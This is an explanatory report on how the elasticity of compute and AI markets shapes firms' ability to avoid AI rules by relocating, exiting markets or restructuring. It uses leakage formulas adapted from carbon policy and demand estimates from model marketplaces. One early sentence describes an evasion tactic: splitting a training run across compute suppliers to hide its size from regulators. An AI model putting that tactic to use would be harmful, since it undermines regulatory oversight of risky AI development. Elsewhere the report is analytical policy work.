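# How the elasticity of compute and AI markets affects whether firms can avoid regulation

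## What is jurisdictional avoidance, and why does elasticity matter for AI rules?

Jurisdictional avoidance means escaping a rule by changing where an activity takes place, where a firm is based or which markets it serves. Companies have long done this in response to taxes, bank regulation and pollution limits. Rules on artificial intelligence (AI) are newer, and most come from a single country or the European Union, but the computers that build and run AI models can serve customers in other countries. How well these rules work depends partly on how easily firms can avoid them in these ways.

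Suppose a developer (a company that builds AI models) plans to spend $100 million on compute, the computing power supplied by specialised chips in data centres. The country where it works then passes a law requiring anyone who trains a large model there to notify a regulator, test the model for dangerous abilities and report the results. The developer estimates that complying will cost $3 million in staff time, outside testers and delay. It has roughly six options, which it can combine.

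- It can comply, pay the $3 million and carry on as planned.
- It can do less: train a smaller model, drop a feature or cancel the project. In a survey covered by Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, a third of European developers at small technology companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, largely because of data handling and safety checks. Another 60% had not.
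- It can run the workload abroad, renting compute in a country without the duty while its staff and head office stay put. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes this argument, without measuring the effect, about taxes on data centres: they give firms a reason to train and run models in another state or country.
- It can move the company itself, with its headquarters and at least some of its people.
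- It can stop selling in the country. This option matters when the law covers everyone who serves customers there, because moving the computers then changes nothing.
- It can conceal what it does, for instance by splitting one training run among several suppliers of compute so that none of them sees its full size.

Jurisdictional avoidance includes running the work abroad, moving the company and leaving the market, and it is often lawful. Hiding a training run from a regulator who has a right to know about it is evasion, which is unlawful. The line between avoidance and evasion can be unclear. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the legal term "avoision" for conduct that follows the letter of a law while defeating its purpose.

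Yew and colleagues study the EU's AI Act, a general law on AI that entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Because the Act aims to protect people in the EU, it covers providers outside the EU if they put a system on the EU market or if people in the EU use its output. A developer that moves its computing from Paris to Dubai but keeps selling in France therefore gains little. By mid-2025, companies were still working out their response to the Act. Yew and colleagues found little documentation of firms sidestepping it, and often had to rely on precedents from other fields.

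Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that governments face a trade-off between regulatory arbitrage, where firms exploit differences between countries' rules, and fragmentation, where those rules diverge. The paper's simplest model has three steps. First, a government decides whether to regulate conduct on its own territory. Companies then either adapt their products or turn to arbitrage. Finally, the government either tolerates some evasion or extends its rule across borders. Whether it needs to extend the rule depends on how many firms chose arbitrage over adapting, which elasticity affects.

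### What elasticity measures

Elasticity is the percentage change in a quantity caused by a 1% change in its price or cost. Elasticity of demand measures how buyers respond. If a rule raises the price of an hour of computing by 3% and customers buy 6% fewer hours, their elasticity of demand is −2, which economists call elastic. If they bought only 1.5% fewer hours, it would be −0.5, which is inelastic.

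Elasticity of supply measures how much sellers change the quantity they offer when the price they receive changes. If data-centre owners earn 4% less per hour of computing after paying for compliance, and respond by offering 2% less capacity, their elasticity of supply is 0.5.

To apply these figures to a reporting or testing duty, we need to express its cost as a share of price. For the developer above, a $3 million cost adds 3% to a $100 million project, but it would add 30% to a $10 million project. An elasticity estimated from small price changes is a poor guide to the effect of a 30% increase. So a duty with a fixed cost may not change a large developer's plans but may cause a small one to cancel or move, even if both are equally sensitive to price.

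Elasticity also depends on whether one measures demand in one country or worldwide. If every country imposed the same 3%, customers could pay it or use less computing. If one country imposes it alone, they can also buy from its neighbour. Demand for computing in that country can therefore be very elastic even if world demand barely responds. A regulator who sees local activity fall by 6% cannot tell from that figure alone how much moved abroad and how much stopped. The difference matters for a safety rule because a risky training run is still risky after it moves to another country.

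Both elasticities are larger in the long run. In the month after a rule takes effect, a customer still has contracts to honour, data stored with one supplier and software set up for that supplier's machines. Three years later, the contracts have lapsed and the customer has had time to rewrite the software. Similarly, the owner of a data centre cannot move it and will keep it running as long as it earns more than it costs to operate. But the owner can build the next one somewhere else.

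Adjustment is even slower further up the supply chain. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes the supply of AI chips as highly inelastic, because entry is difficult and producers cannot raise output quickly. The machines that print the finest circuits took decades and billions of dollars to develop. These delays make early evidence easy to misread, because a rule that has driven no companies away after a year may already have changed where they plan to build.

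### What holds each part of the industry in place

The AI industry is a supply chain that runs from chip makers to users. Chip makers supply the hardware for data centres. Compute providers, such as cloud companies, own or rent out large amounts of computing power. Developers use it to build models (training) and to run them to answer users' requests (inference). These groups differ in how closely they are tied to their locations.

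Chip production is the most concentrated stage of the AI supply chain. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024, TSMC of Taiwan made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and relied on machines from a single supplier, ASML of the Netherlands. Firms do not relocate factories like these to avoid a reporting duty, but the chips themselves are small, valuable and easy to ship.

Data centres are the hardest part of the AI supply chain to move once they are built. A large one can cover the area of several football fields and cost billions of dollars, and its builders need permits and an allocation of electricity. Its users, however, can be anywhere with a good internet connection. Whoever holds the chips can cut off a user's access, which is much harder to do with data, algorithms or a published model. A government therefore has much more control over the data centres in its territory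 than over their customers, who can rent computing power elsewhere.

Compute providers often have sites in many countries. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, point out that Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters in the United States but data centres across many jurisdictions, partly to reduce delays for customers and partly to withstand local disruptions. A customer may therefore be able to move a workload abroad without changing provider. But a provider that leaves a country's territory can still be subject to its law. In 2018, the United States passed the CLOUD Act after it had trouble getting data that American providers stored overseas.

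Staff, investors and customers tie developers to a jurisdiction, but the model itself is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Computers used for inference constantly exchange traffic with customers, whereas those used for training mostly read data stored on site. Training therefore has less reason to be near the model's eventual users, and is probably easier to move abroad than inference, provided that a suitable data centre has room.

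*The geography of AI firms* (Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) identifies 1,246 producers of AI products and services, each worth more than $500 million, in 32 economies. Nearly 700 are in the United States and around 250 in China, together about three-quarters of the total. The paper sorts the firms into compute, cloud infrastructure, data tools, models and applications, and finds that most economies specialise in a few of these. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom lean towards compute, while the euro area, Canada and Israel lean towards applications. A rule on the sale of AI applications would therefore affect a larger share of the euro area's AI firms than a rule on chips would. However, the paper counts firms by home economy, and their computing often happens elsewhere.

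Users also mostly stay where they are. A hospital or bank will not move to another country to get a better chatbot. This makes a destination-based rule, which applies where the customer is, harder to avoid than an origin-based rule, which applies where the computing or development takes place. Users can still get around a destination-based rule by reaching foreign services over the internet or by running an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, on any computer with enough capacity.

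### Where the question comes from

Elasticity became part of the debate through proposals to regulate AI by regulating compute. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government make compute providers check the identity of their largest customers, as banks do. Egan and Heim saw an advantage over chip export controls, because a provider can cut off remote access at any time, while no one can recall a chip after it has left the country.

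They expected the burden to be light, since only a handful of developers trained models large enough to qualify, and they thought American dominance of cloud computing would make even a domestic scheme matter worldwide. But they warned that the United States could not shape the market alone for long. Trying to do so might make its providers less attractive, push the customers who most value privacy towards places with lighter rules and, over time, weaken its lead in compute and AI. In elasticity terms, they were describing a small response at first and a larger one later.

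Sastry and colleagues used the term "regulatory flight" for activities moving to less heavily regulated jurisdictions. They listed it among the open research questions, asking which measures on compute would lose most of their effect this way and how governments could make it less likely. In one of their examples, customers may prefer whichever provider is least able to monitor them. This complicates estimates of elasticity, because those customers are responding to a loss of confidentiality, which prices don't record.

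Later in 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed a bigger role for compute providers. Besides protecting models from theft and recording who uses large amounts of compute, providers would verify some of what customers do and, in some cases, cut off those who break the rules. Heim and colleagues worried that if one country imposed these rules alone, even one with a large market share, providers and customers might move to places with lighter regulation. Data centres were already spread around the world and customers already used them remotely, so the market could shift fairly easily. The effect could also be self-reinforcing, since a country that loses market share can see less of the activity it wanted to oversee. Some governments might even try to attract the business, as Ireland did with low corporate taxes.

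They proposed international coordination as a remedy but did not claim to know how large the problem was. They wrote that further work would benefit from "analysis on the elasticity of the global compute and AI markets" and on how far businesses will go to avoid oversight.

Companies have made the same warning with more confidence. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that OpenAI has argued that regulatory arbitrage will drive AI development to jurisdictions with minimal oversight. The paper rejects the wider belief behind this argument, that a country must give up safety rules to stay competitive because they slow developers down so much. Much of the disagreement is over how much the rules cost and how strongly firms respond to that cost.

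### What researchers have measured so far

As of December 2026, no published study has measured this elasticity for AI oversight rules, meaning how much computing or AI development shrinks, moves abroad or stays put when an oversight rule raises its cost by a given percentage.

*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, is the nearest work, and it examines how share prices responded in April 2021, when the EU's AI Act was first proposed. Firms that combined a deeper presence in the EU with faster hiring for AI earned higher returns around the announcement. These firms also increased the share of their revenue from the EU when their competitors were less established there. Investors seem to have thought that experience with European regulation would have some value under the new law, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that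 firms simply leave when they face regulation. But share prices reflect what investors expect firms to earn, so they don't show where firms trained their models.

Individual relocations are also hard to interpret. Computer Weekly described a flight of AI start-ups from Norway and blamed both high taxes on entrepreneurs and burdensome EU regulation. Of the companies it named, Gelato said it was moving to Sweden because of tax, and the robotics firm 1X, which left for Silicon Valley, blamed tax laws that made it harder to hire foreign engineers. Cognite went to the United States to grow faster. Sweden is in the EU, so Gelato is very unlikely to have moved to escape EU rules. These cases show that AI companies do move, but not how many would have stayed under a different AI law.

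The evidence is therefore indirect. The most relevant studies cover cloud computing and privacy law, which involve much the same kind of infrastructure that AI uses. Kässi and Lehdonvirta, for example, study restrictions on cross-border data flows and investment in data centres. There is a longer record of how firms respond to differences between countries in carbon prices, corporate taxes and bank rules, but the activities involved are less like AI. Estimates from heavy industry may understate how easily computing moves, because a data centre abroad can deliver over the internet, while a cement works has to ship its product to the buyer.

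## How do elasticities determine how much activity leaves?

Economists who study carbon prices have formulas for how much production moves when one region raises its costs and its neighbours don't. The same formulas apply to compute if we replace a tonne of steel or copper with an hour of computing. The inputs are the regulated region's share of the market, the cost of the rule, and the elasticities of supply and demand. The results depend heavily on whether the rule applies where the computing takes place or where the customer is. Most of the inputs are unknown for AI oversight rules, so the worked examples below use illustrative values, not estimates for AI.

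### When the rule applies where the computing happens

Suppose all compute trades in one world market at one price, and an hour bought in one country is as good as an hour bought in another. A group of countries supplies a share s of the total and adopts an origin-based rule. Complying costs data centres there a fraction T of the price of each hour. Three elasticities describe the response: r for supply in the regulated region, u for supply elsewhere and e for world demand. (Demand falls when the price rises, so e would normally have a minus sign, but the formulas are easier to read if e is a positive number.)

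The rule makes it less profitable to supply compute in the regulated region, so the region offers less and the world price rises by some percentage, p. Regulated data centres collect the higher price but pay the cost, so their earnings per hour change by p − T and their output changes by r·(p − T). This is a fall, because T is larger than p. Data centres elsewhere collect the higher price and pay nothing extra, so they raise output by u·p. Customers buy e·p less. The changes in supply, weighted by each region's share, must add up to the change in demand:

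s·r·(p − T) + (1 − s)·u·p = −e·p

Solving for p gives the price rise:

p = s·r·T / (e + s·r + (1 − s)·u)

The leakage rate is the increase in activity outside the rule's reach divided by the decrease inside it. For every hour that the regulated region stops supplying, either someone else supplies it or customers go without. Supply elsewhere rises by (1 − s)·u·p and world demand falls by e·p, so regulated output must fall by the sum of the two. Dividing the first amount by that sum cancels p:

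leakage rate = (1 − s)·u / (e + (1 − s)·u)

*Subglobal Climate Agreements and Energy-intensive Activities* (Lanz, Rutherford and Tilton, 2013) derives the same result for a carbon tax, with an extra term for how polluting each region is. The cost of the rule, T, and r both affect how many hours the regulated region loses, but neither affects the leakage rate, which is the share of those hours that reappears elsewhere. That share depends only on the region's market share, on demand and on supply elsewhere. So evidence that domestic data centres barely respond to costs suggests that few hours will leave, but a regulator can't use it to work out what fraction of them will reappear abroad.

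The table shows three illustrative cases. In each, the regulated region supplies 75% of the world's compute (s = 0.75), the rule costs 5% of the price (T = 5%), and r = 1.

| Supply elasticity elsewhere (u) | Demand elasticity (e) | World price | Regulated output | Output elsewhere | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | +2.1% | −2.9% | +0.4% | 5% |
| 4 | 1 | +1.4% | −3.6% | +5.5% | 50% |
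| 4 | 0.3 | +1.8% | −3.2% | +7.3% | 77% |

In the first case, data centres elsewhere can hardly expand, so most of the lost activity stops. In the second, they expand easily and replace half of the lost activity. Regulated output falls by similar amounts in both cases, but leakage is about ten times higher in the second. In the third case, customers are less willing to go without compute, so regulated output falls by less than in the second case, but a larger share of the lost output moves abroad.

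Ivey Energy Centre's *Leakage and Avoided Emissions from Oil and Gas Production* (2022) describes the extreme cases for oil, which also apply to compute: nothing leaks if outside suppliers can't expand at all, and everything leaks if customers will pay any price. Published assumptions about compute supply fall near both ends of the range. Sastry and colleagues describe the supply of AI chips as highly inelastic. Pass wrote *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) while consulting for a blockchain company, and the main version of its model assumes that anyone can enter the compute market at the same fixed cost. That makes supply perfectly elastic, and if it were true of countries outside the rule, an origin-based rule would leak 100%. Neither is a measurement of how quickly data centres abroad would expand in response to regulation elsewhere.

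Leakage also depends heavily on the region's market share. If the region supplied 25% of the world's compute instead of 75%, leakage in the second case would be 75% instead of 50%, because there would be more outside capacity to respond. The share s includes only the supply that the rule covers. If a compute threshold exempts smaller firms, they count as outside suppliers even if they are within the region, so some of the leakage will be domestic.

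Supply and demand both become more elastic in the long run, so leakage could rise or fall over time. Lanz and colleagues point out that the leakage rate could fall if the elasticity of demand grows faster than that of supply.

A leakage rate is a share of the activity lost in the regulated region, so even a high rate can mean little relocation if that loss is small. In the first case in the table, the price rises by 2.1%, so owners of regulated data centres absorb the other 2.9 points of the 5% cost, while owners elsewhere earn 2.1% more per hour. Lanz and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated a carbon tax on copper. Most of the tax came out of the returns to existing mines and plants, so emissions in the taxing countries fell by less than 1%, and long-run leakage was around 30% of that reduction.

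### When the rule applies where the customer is

A destination-based rule acts on the demand side of the market. Suppose the regulated countries buy a share d of the world's compute, and the rule adds a cost to each hour of compute that customers in those countries buy, wherever the computing takes place. Those customers buy less, so the world price, excluding the regulatory cost, falls. Customers elsewhere, who don't pay the regulatory cost, buy more at the lower price.

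If the price falls by q, purchases elsewhere rise by (1 − d)·e·q, where e is now the elasticity of demand outside the regulated countries. World supply falls by v·q, where v is its elasticity. Purchases inside must have fallen by the sum of the two, so:

leakage rate = (1 − d)·e / (v + (1 − d)·e)

The roles of supply and demand are reversed from the origin-based case, where elastic supply elsewhere made leakage high. With illustrative values of d = 0.25 and e = 1, leakage is 79% when supply is inelastic (v = 0.2) and 16% when it is elastic (v = 4).

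The reversal comes from how data centre owners respond to weaker demand. When supply is nearly fixed, they cut their prices until someone else buys the hours that regulated customers give up. When supply is elastic, they supply less, and most of the activity disappears. But even at a leakage rate of 79%, no regulated firm has escaped the rule, because every company that sells to customers in the regulated countries still has to comply. The extra use abroad was never going to be covered. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* can therefore reasonably describe consumption as harder to relocate than computation, even though a tax on consumption can produce a high leakage rate.

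*Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country* (Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues, 2014) shows that, for a small country that trades oil, leakage from cutting its own production and leakage from cutting its own consumption add up to 100%, so if one is 70%, the other is 30%. The formulas above give the same result when s and d are close to zero and u equals v. A small country that expects high leakage from an origin-based rule should therefore expect much less from a destination-based one, provided both rules act on the same market.

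A country can also restrict supply and demand together. *Partners, Not Rivals* (Prest 2022) explains that restricting supply raises the world price, so producers elsewhere produce more, while restricting demand lowers it, so consumers elsewhere consume more. If a country reduces both by the same number of barrels, the two effects on price cancel, and nobody elsewhere has a reason to produce or consume more. The same would be true of hours of computing, but an oversight rule doesn't set quantities, so it would balance the two only by luck. *Complementary Climate Policies for Supply and Demand* (Asheim and Harstad 2026) adds that when an agreement between countries restricts only demand, fuel becomes cheaper, which raises the gain to any country that leaves.

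Leakage also depends on whether one counts the use of compute or its production. *Overlapping Climate Policies* (Perino, Ritz and van Benthem, 2019) finds that policies which raise producers' costs always leak, sometimes by more than 100%, while policies which reduce demand for the product have negative leakage. This differs from the 79% above because the paper counts emissions where production takes place. Suppose the rule in the inelastic example costs 5% and regulated customers also have a demand elasticity of 1. The world price falls by about 1%, so customers abroad use more compute, while data centres everywhere, including those abroad, supply about 0.2% less. A regulator worried about what people do with AI should count the change in use abroad, and one worried about where training takes place should count the change in production abroad.

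An AI developer buys compute and sells AI services. If a rule raises its costs, it will probably buy less compute, which makes compute cheaper for its foreign rivals. It will also charge more for its services, which sends customers to those rivals. Böhringer and Rosendahl (2026), in *Understanding Carbon Leakage*, study the equivalent effects for industries that burn fossil fuels. They show that the two effects reinforce each other but respond to elasticities in opposite ways. Leakage through the fuel market falls as fuel supply becomes more elastic and rises as fuel demand does, while leakage through lost competitiveness does the reverse. In their simulations for the European Union, the fuel market accounts for more of the leakage unless fuel supply is quite elastic and fuel demand quite inelastic. By analogy, inelastic compute supply would suggest that more of the leakage from a rule on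 developers comes through cheaper compute and less through lost customers, but it would not settle how much leakage there is in total.

### When firms move all at once or not at all

Both formulas describe a market that adjusts smoothly, a few per cent at a time. A single developer usually can't move 3% of its head office. It moves if:

regulatory cost avoided > relocation cost + profit lost by moving

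The developer from the previous section faces a $3 million compliance cost on a $100 million project. Suppose moving would cost it $8 million in legal work, broken contracts, lost staff and delay, and would reduce its profit by $1 million a year because it would be further from its customers. For one project, moving saves $3 million and costs $9 million, so the developer stays. If it plans one such project a year for five years, moving saves $15 million and costs $13 million, ignoring interest, so it moves. The number of projects matters because the developer pays the $8 million only once but avoids the compliance cost every year. It would stay if it expected the new country to adopt a similar rule after two years.

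When many developers make these decisions, departures can jump suddenly as the cost of a rule rises. Imagine 100 developers of equal size whose total costs of moving, including lost profit, are spread evenly between 8% and 12% of what they spend. A rule that costs 5% of spending would move none of them, so an economist who studied it would estimate a relocation response of zero. But doubling the cost to 10% would move half of them, and a cost above 12% would move them all. If the costs of moving were spread more widely, say from zero to 50%, departures would rise gradually with the cost of the rule, and the smooth model would be a reasonable approximation. The response therefore depends on how many firms are close to the margin, which regulators can't easily observe.

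Simulations of heavy industry suggest that relocation can greatly increase carbon leakage. Most economy-wide models put leakage between 5% and 40%, but Babiker's model, which lets plants relocate, puts it between 50% and 130% (Ritz 2009, *Carbon leakage under incomplete environmental regulation*).

Relocation costs may be much lower for digital activities. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) examines what happened to initial coin offerings, in which companies raise money by selling new digital tokens, after the US securities regulator signalled tougher enforcement in July 2017. It argues that issuers could credibly shift to Europe because their sales were mobile by design and reached buyers anywhere. A coin offering needs little more than a website and a legal entity. An AI developer resembles an issuer in some ways if it rents its compute, but not if it owns a data centre and has a long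 power contract.

Firms can get around some rules without moving. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* warns that limits based on training compute or model size are brittle and encourage firms to restructure around the cutoff. A developer just above a compute threshold may be able to escape the rule by training a slightly smaller model, which would cost far less than moving abroad. For such firms, the left side of the condition needs to exceed only a very small number.

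Under a destination-based rule, a firm leaves only if complying would cost more than the profit it would lose by giving up the customers the rule covers.

### Counting harm instead of volume

Governments introduce testing requirements to make AI development safer, so the final measure of such a rule should be safety rather than how much computing leaves. A testing requirement could succeed completely without anyone using less compute. It could also fail even though almost every firm stays, if the few that leave are the ones it was meant for.

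Harm can be added to the model in a simple way. Let Q0 be the amount of regulated activity before the rule and Q1 the amount that stays. Each unit causes expected harm h0 before the rule, counting both how likely an accident or misuse is and how bad it would be. The rule lowers this to h1 for activity that stays. A fraction L of the lost activity reappears elsewhere, where L is the leakage rate, and each of those units causes harm hU. Total harm was h0·Q0 and is now h1·Q1 + hU·L·(Q0 − Q1). The reduction is therefore:

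(h0 − h1)·Q1 + (h0 − hU·L)·(Q0 − Q1)

Regulation has a benefit when it makes the remaining activity safer. It also causes some activity to leave, and the effect of that is negative if what reappears abroad causes more harm than what disappeared at home.

Suppose, again for illustration, that 96 of 100 units stay and the rule cuts their harm per unit from 1 to 0.7. Half of the lost activity reappears abroad, where it is three times as harmful as it was before the rule. The units that stay reduce harm by 0.3 × 96 = 28.8. The 4 lost units remove 4 of harm at home but add 2 × 3 = 6 abroad, a net increase of 2. Total harm still falls by 26.8, from 100 to 73.2, despite 50% leakage and the greater harm per unit abroad.

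Leakage in this example is only about 18% when measured in harm, because harm falls by 32.8 at home and rises by 6 abroad. Ritz's work on carbon explains why this rate differs from leakage measured by volume. He breaks carbon leakage into how dirty outside firms are relative to regulated ones, how much output shifts, and how much regulated firms clean up. In his illustration for European steel, leakage is about 75% if regulated mills can only cut output, but around 25–30% if they also reduce emissions per tonne by about 20%. An oversight rule works mainly by making the activity that stays less harmful, so its success depends much more on h1 than a volume measure would suggest.

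If the rule adds paperwork without improving safety, h1 equals h0 and the first part of the formula is zero. In the example above, total harm would rise by 2. The case against an ineffective rule is therefore stronger when firms can leave, because even a little relocation can increase total harm.

An effective rule can also backfire. In this example, total harm would rise only if the activity that reappears abroad were more than 16.4 times as harmful per unit as the original. That seems unlikely if all AI development is about equally risky, but less so if most of the risk comes from a few projects and those are the ones that move abroad.

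Suppose instead that the units are not equally harmful, and that 4 of the 100 cause 60% of the harm while the other 96 cause 40%. The rule makes the 96 units 30% safer, which removes 12% of the original total harm. The 4 risky units move abroad and continue at full scale. If they are exactly as dangerous there, the total falls by only that 12%, and the rule does nothing about the units that cause most of the harm. If they become more than 20% more dangerous, because no one tests them or because the developer drops other precautions too, total harm rises. Measured by volume, the rule would look successful in both cases, because 96% of activity stays and complies.

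Firms that leave may be riskier than average. Complying with a rule costs the most for firms whose practices are furthest from what it requires, so those firms have the most to gain from moving. But the developers of the most capable models may also have the largest investments and the most customers to lose. Which effect is larger will differ from rule to rule, and I don't think the economic model can determine it.

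Whose activity grows abroad also matters. Fowlie and Reguant (2020), in *Mitigating Emissions Leakage in Incomplete Carbon Markets*, criticise the usual measures of leakage risk for relying on how much domestic industry emits, when leakage depends more directly on how much foreign producers emit and how much they expand. For AI, the extra compute used abroad may go to a hospital's scheduling software or to a developer that does no safety testing. Both would count equally towards the leakage rate, but hU would be close to zero for the scheduling software and possibly very high for the developer.

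### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that no seller is large enough to influence the price, but a few firms hold large shares of much of the AI supply chain. Ritz finds that in such markets, under fairly weak conditions, more than half of the output that regulated firms give up goes to their unregulated rivals. In the simplest version, with a straight-line demand curve and n unregulated firms, the share is n/(n + 1), or 50% with one rival and 75% with three. This formula assumes that rivals can expand at a constant cost per unit, which is doubtful when chips or electricity are scarce. Market power also affects how much a partial rule achieves for its cost. *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage* (Fowlie 2008) simulates carbon trading in California's electricity sector. In the simulation, a rule that exempted out-of-state producers achieved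 about a third of the emissions reductions of a rule covering all producers, at more than twice the cost per ton.

Compute also varies as a product. Training a very large model takes many chips with fast connections between them, so spare capacity scattered across small data centres abroad is not a substitute. A bank may want compute in its own country so that its data stays there. Ritz finds that leakage can be much lower when products differ a lot. Treating compute as several markets, each with its own elasticities, would be more accurate than using a single world figure, which could overstate leakage in some markets and understate it in others.

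Economies of scale can make relocation self-reinforcing. *Climate Cooperation and Spatial Industrial Relocation* (Martiradonna, 2026) models how a cluster of industry attracts more industry. In the model, small differences between places either fade or grow, depending on whether carbon policy is above or below a threshold, so two policies of similar strength can lead to very different outcomes. The formulas in this section would not capture that threshold, because they assume that a slightly higher cost always has a slightly larger effect. In the model, moving a fixed amount of activity can also change total harm if harm per unit rises with concentration. Something similar could hold for AI if one very large training run is riskier than ten small ones that use the same total compute.

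Finally, the model assumes that firms respond to a rule once it exists, while in practice they try to influence it beforehand. A company that warns of development moving elsewhere, as OpenAI has, may be describing its plans or bargaining. The government doesn't know the company's relocation cost, so a threat to leave can weaken a rule even if the company would have stayed. Governments also act strategically. In Martiradonna's model, each government values the industry on its own territory, and they can end up with a policy on the unstable side of the threshold when cooperation would have put them on the stable side.

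## How strongly does demand for AI respond to price?

The leakage formulas depend on how much less compute customers would buy in total if it cost more everywhere. Most published estimates for AI instead measure how readily customers switch between sellers, which is usually a much larger quantity.

Suppose a company runs an open-weight model on its own computers and sells access to it. A new rule raises its costs, so it raises its price by 10% and sells 11% fewer tokens. (Sellers price the use of language models by the token, a unit of text roughly as long as a short word.) Of every 11 tokens it loses, customers buy 8 from another host of the same model, replace 2 with a different model and do without 1. The host's own elasticity of demand is −1.1. But if every seller of every model raised its price by 10%, customers could not avoid the increase by switching. Total use would fall by only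 1%, an elasticity of −0.1.

The demand response in a leakage calculation for the world market should be the change in total use when prices change, rather than switching between sellers. Switching shows how easily customers leave a regulated seller. This matters most under an origin-based rule, because a customer can then buy the same model from a host abroad.

### Switching between sellers of the same model

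Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) made the most direct estimate of this kind of switching in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They used data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. The price estimate uses only OpenRouter data on open-weight models, because several hosts often sell the same open-weight model at different prices. It is based on 32,539 observations, each the number of tokens one host processed for one model on one day.

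Better models tend to cost more and attract more customers, so demand can look less responsive to price than it is. When Demirer and colleagues compared all models and hosts on the same date, they found an elasticity of −0.55. Allowing for lasting differences between models changed the estimate to −1.08. Their preferred estimate is −1.11, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.7 to −1.5. It also allows for lasting differences between hosts and for anything that affected a whole model on a given day, such as a burst of publicity, so it is based on changes in a host's price relative to its rivals.

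A host that raised its price by 5% while its rivals did not would lose about 5.5% of its tokens. That is a modest loss, given that rivals sell access to an identical model. One reason may be that hosts differ in speed, reliability and how they handle customers' data. The estimate combines choices made by customers with choices made by OpenRouter's software, which picks a host partly by price for customers who let it. It also covers only responses over days, whereas customers might take months to switch hosts because of a lasting price difference.

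Total use should respond less than this, since much of the use one host loses goes to another. Demirer and colleagues therefore see little support for a short-run "Jevons paradox", in which AI becomes cheaper to run and people use so much more of it that it consumes more resources in total. This paradox would require the elasticity of total use to be greater than 1 in absolute value. They leave open the possibility of a larger response over several years, because firms need time to decide where to use AI.

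### Switching between models

Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, used weekly data from August 2025 to February 2026 to study choices between models, including closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. Developers hardly ever changed the price of an existing model in that time, so Lisk grouped 53 models into 20 products, such as one company's flagships or its low-cost models. A product's average price does change, but partly because customers shift towards cheaper models within it. Lisk tried to correct for this by predicting prices from information about competing products.

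The method also requires the size of the whole market, including purchases that don't go through OpenRouter. Lisk could not observe this, so the main estimate assumes the market was twice OpenRouter's usage. The table shows how the results change with that assumption. The last column follows from the coefficients in Lisk's paper but does not appear there. If all prices rise together, no product becomes cheaper relative to another, so customers can respond only by leaving OpenRouter. The modeled change in demand is then the price coefficient times the share of the market outside OpenRouter.

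| Assumed market size, as a multiple of OpenRouter's usage | Average elasticity for one product | Implied elasticity if all prices change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −1.10 | −0.08 |
| 2 | −0.78 | −0.11 |
| 2.5 | −1.21 | −0.07 |

At a multiple of 3, the model broke down and gave a positive elasticity. In each of the other cases, the implied response to a general price rise is close to −0.1. This is weak evidence because no general price rise took place, so the estimate comes from how customers react to price differences between products. Customers who leave OpenRouter may also buy the same AI model directly from its developer, which would leave total AI use unchanged.

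Customers change models quickly when a better one appears. According to Demirer and colleagues, the ten leading models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had around 60% of its usage, and none of them had existed in February. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell almost one for one as usage of the new model grew, while rival developers' models lost very little usage.

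In the Azure data, the share of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025, but most of these firms still put over 90% of their usage on a single model. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as experimentation. If so, firms are more loyal to one model than the number of models they try suggests. But a firm that has already tested an alternative could switch to it faster if its main supplier raised prices sharply or left the market.

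### Why most customers don't choose the cheapest model

Open-weight models offer a way around a rule that raises the price of closed ones, and they are already much cheaper. Demirer and colleagues found that they cost 87% less than closed models with the same score on an index of capability tests, which the paper rounds to 90%. Even so, their share of OpenRouter's tokens was only about 25% in January 2025. It climbed to 45% in August as more capable open-weight models came out, then fell back to 25% by December, after xAI released a popular closed model for coding. (The paper's introduction describes the share as consistently below 30%, which doesn't match this series.)

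Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found a similar pattern on OpenRouter, where closed models processed 80% of tokens on average despite costing about six times as much as open-weight models. The best open-weight models typically caught up with the best closed ones within three to six months. Some customers paid more for a closed model even when an open-weight one scored higher on benchmarks. Nagle and Yue calculate that moving this usage to the better and cheaper models would have cut average prices by over 70% and saved customers across the whole market about $24.8 billion in 2025. They suggest that switching costs, trust in a brand or reluctance to use foreign models might explain why customers didn't switch, but they could not separate these causes. Benchmarks may also miss qualities that customers care about, in which case the savings would be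 smaller.

Price changes don't seem to move many customers between open and closed products either. In Lisk's main estimate, a 10% price rise for one leading product increases demand by about 1.3% for each other leading product of the same type, but by less than 0.1% for each one of the other type. This ratio of about 15 to 1 is more stable than the elasticities in the table, as long as the assumed market size stays close to the main case.

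If most customers stay with closed models despite an 80–90% discount on open-weight ones, a compliance cost of 5% probably won't drive many of them away. This is less certain for customers who were already close to switching, and it doesn't apply to people who choose open-weight models to avoid oversight. The rise to 45% in 2025 also suggests that a rule could push more customers towards open-weight models if it held back the quality of closed ones.

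### What happened when prices fell by up to 90%

From 27 July to 14 August 2026, OpenRouter ran something close to a pricing experiment by offering two new OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, at half price. On 30 July, OpenAI also cut its list prices by 20% for Terra and 80% for Luna. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) linked these cuts partly to more efficient systems and partly to competition from Chinese open-weight models. For most of the period, customers therefore paid 60% less than the original list price for Terra and 90% less for Luna.

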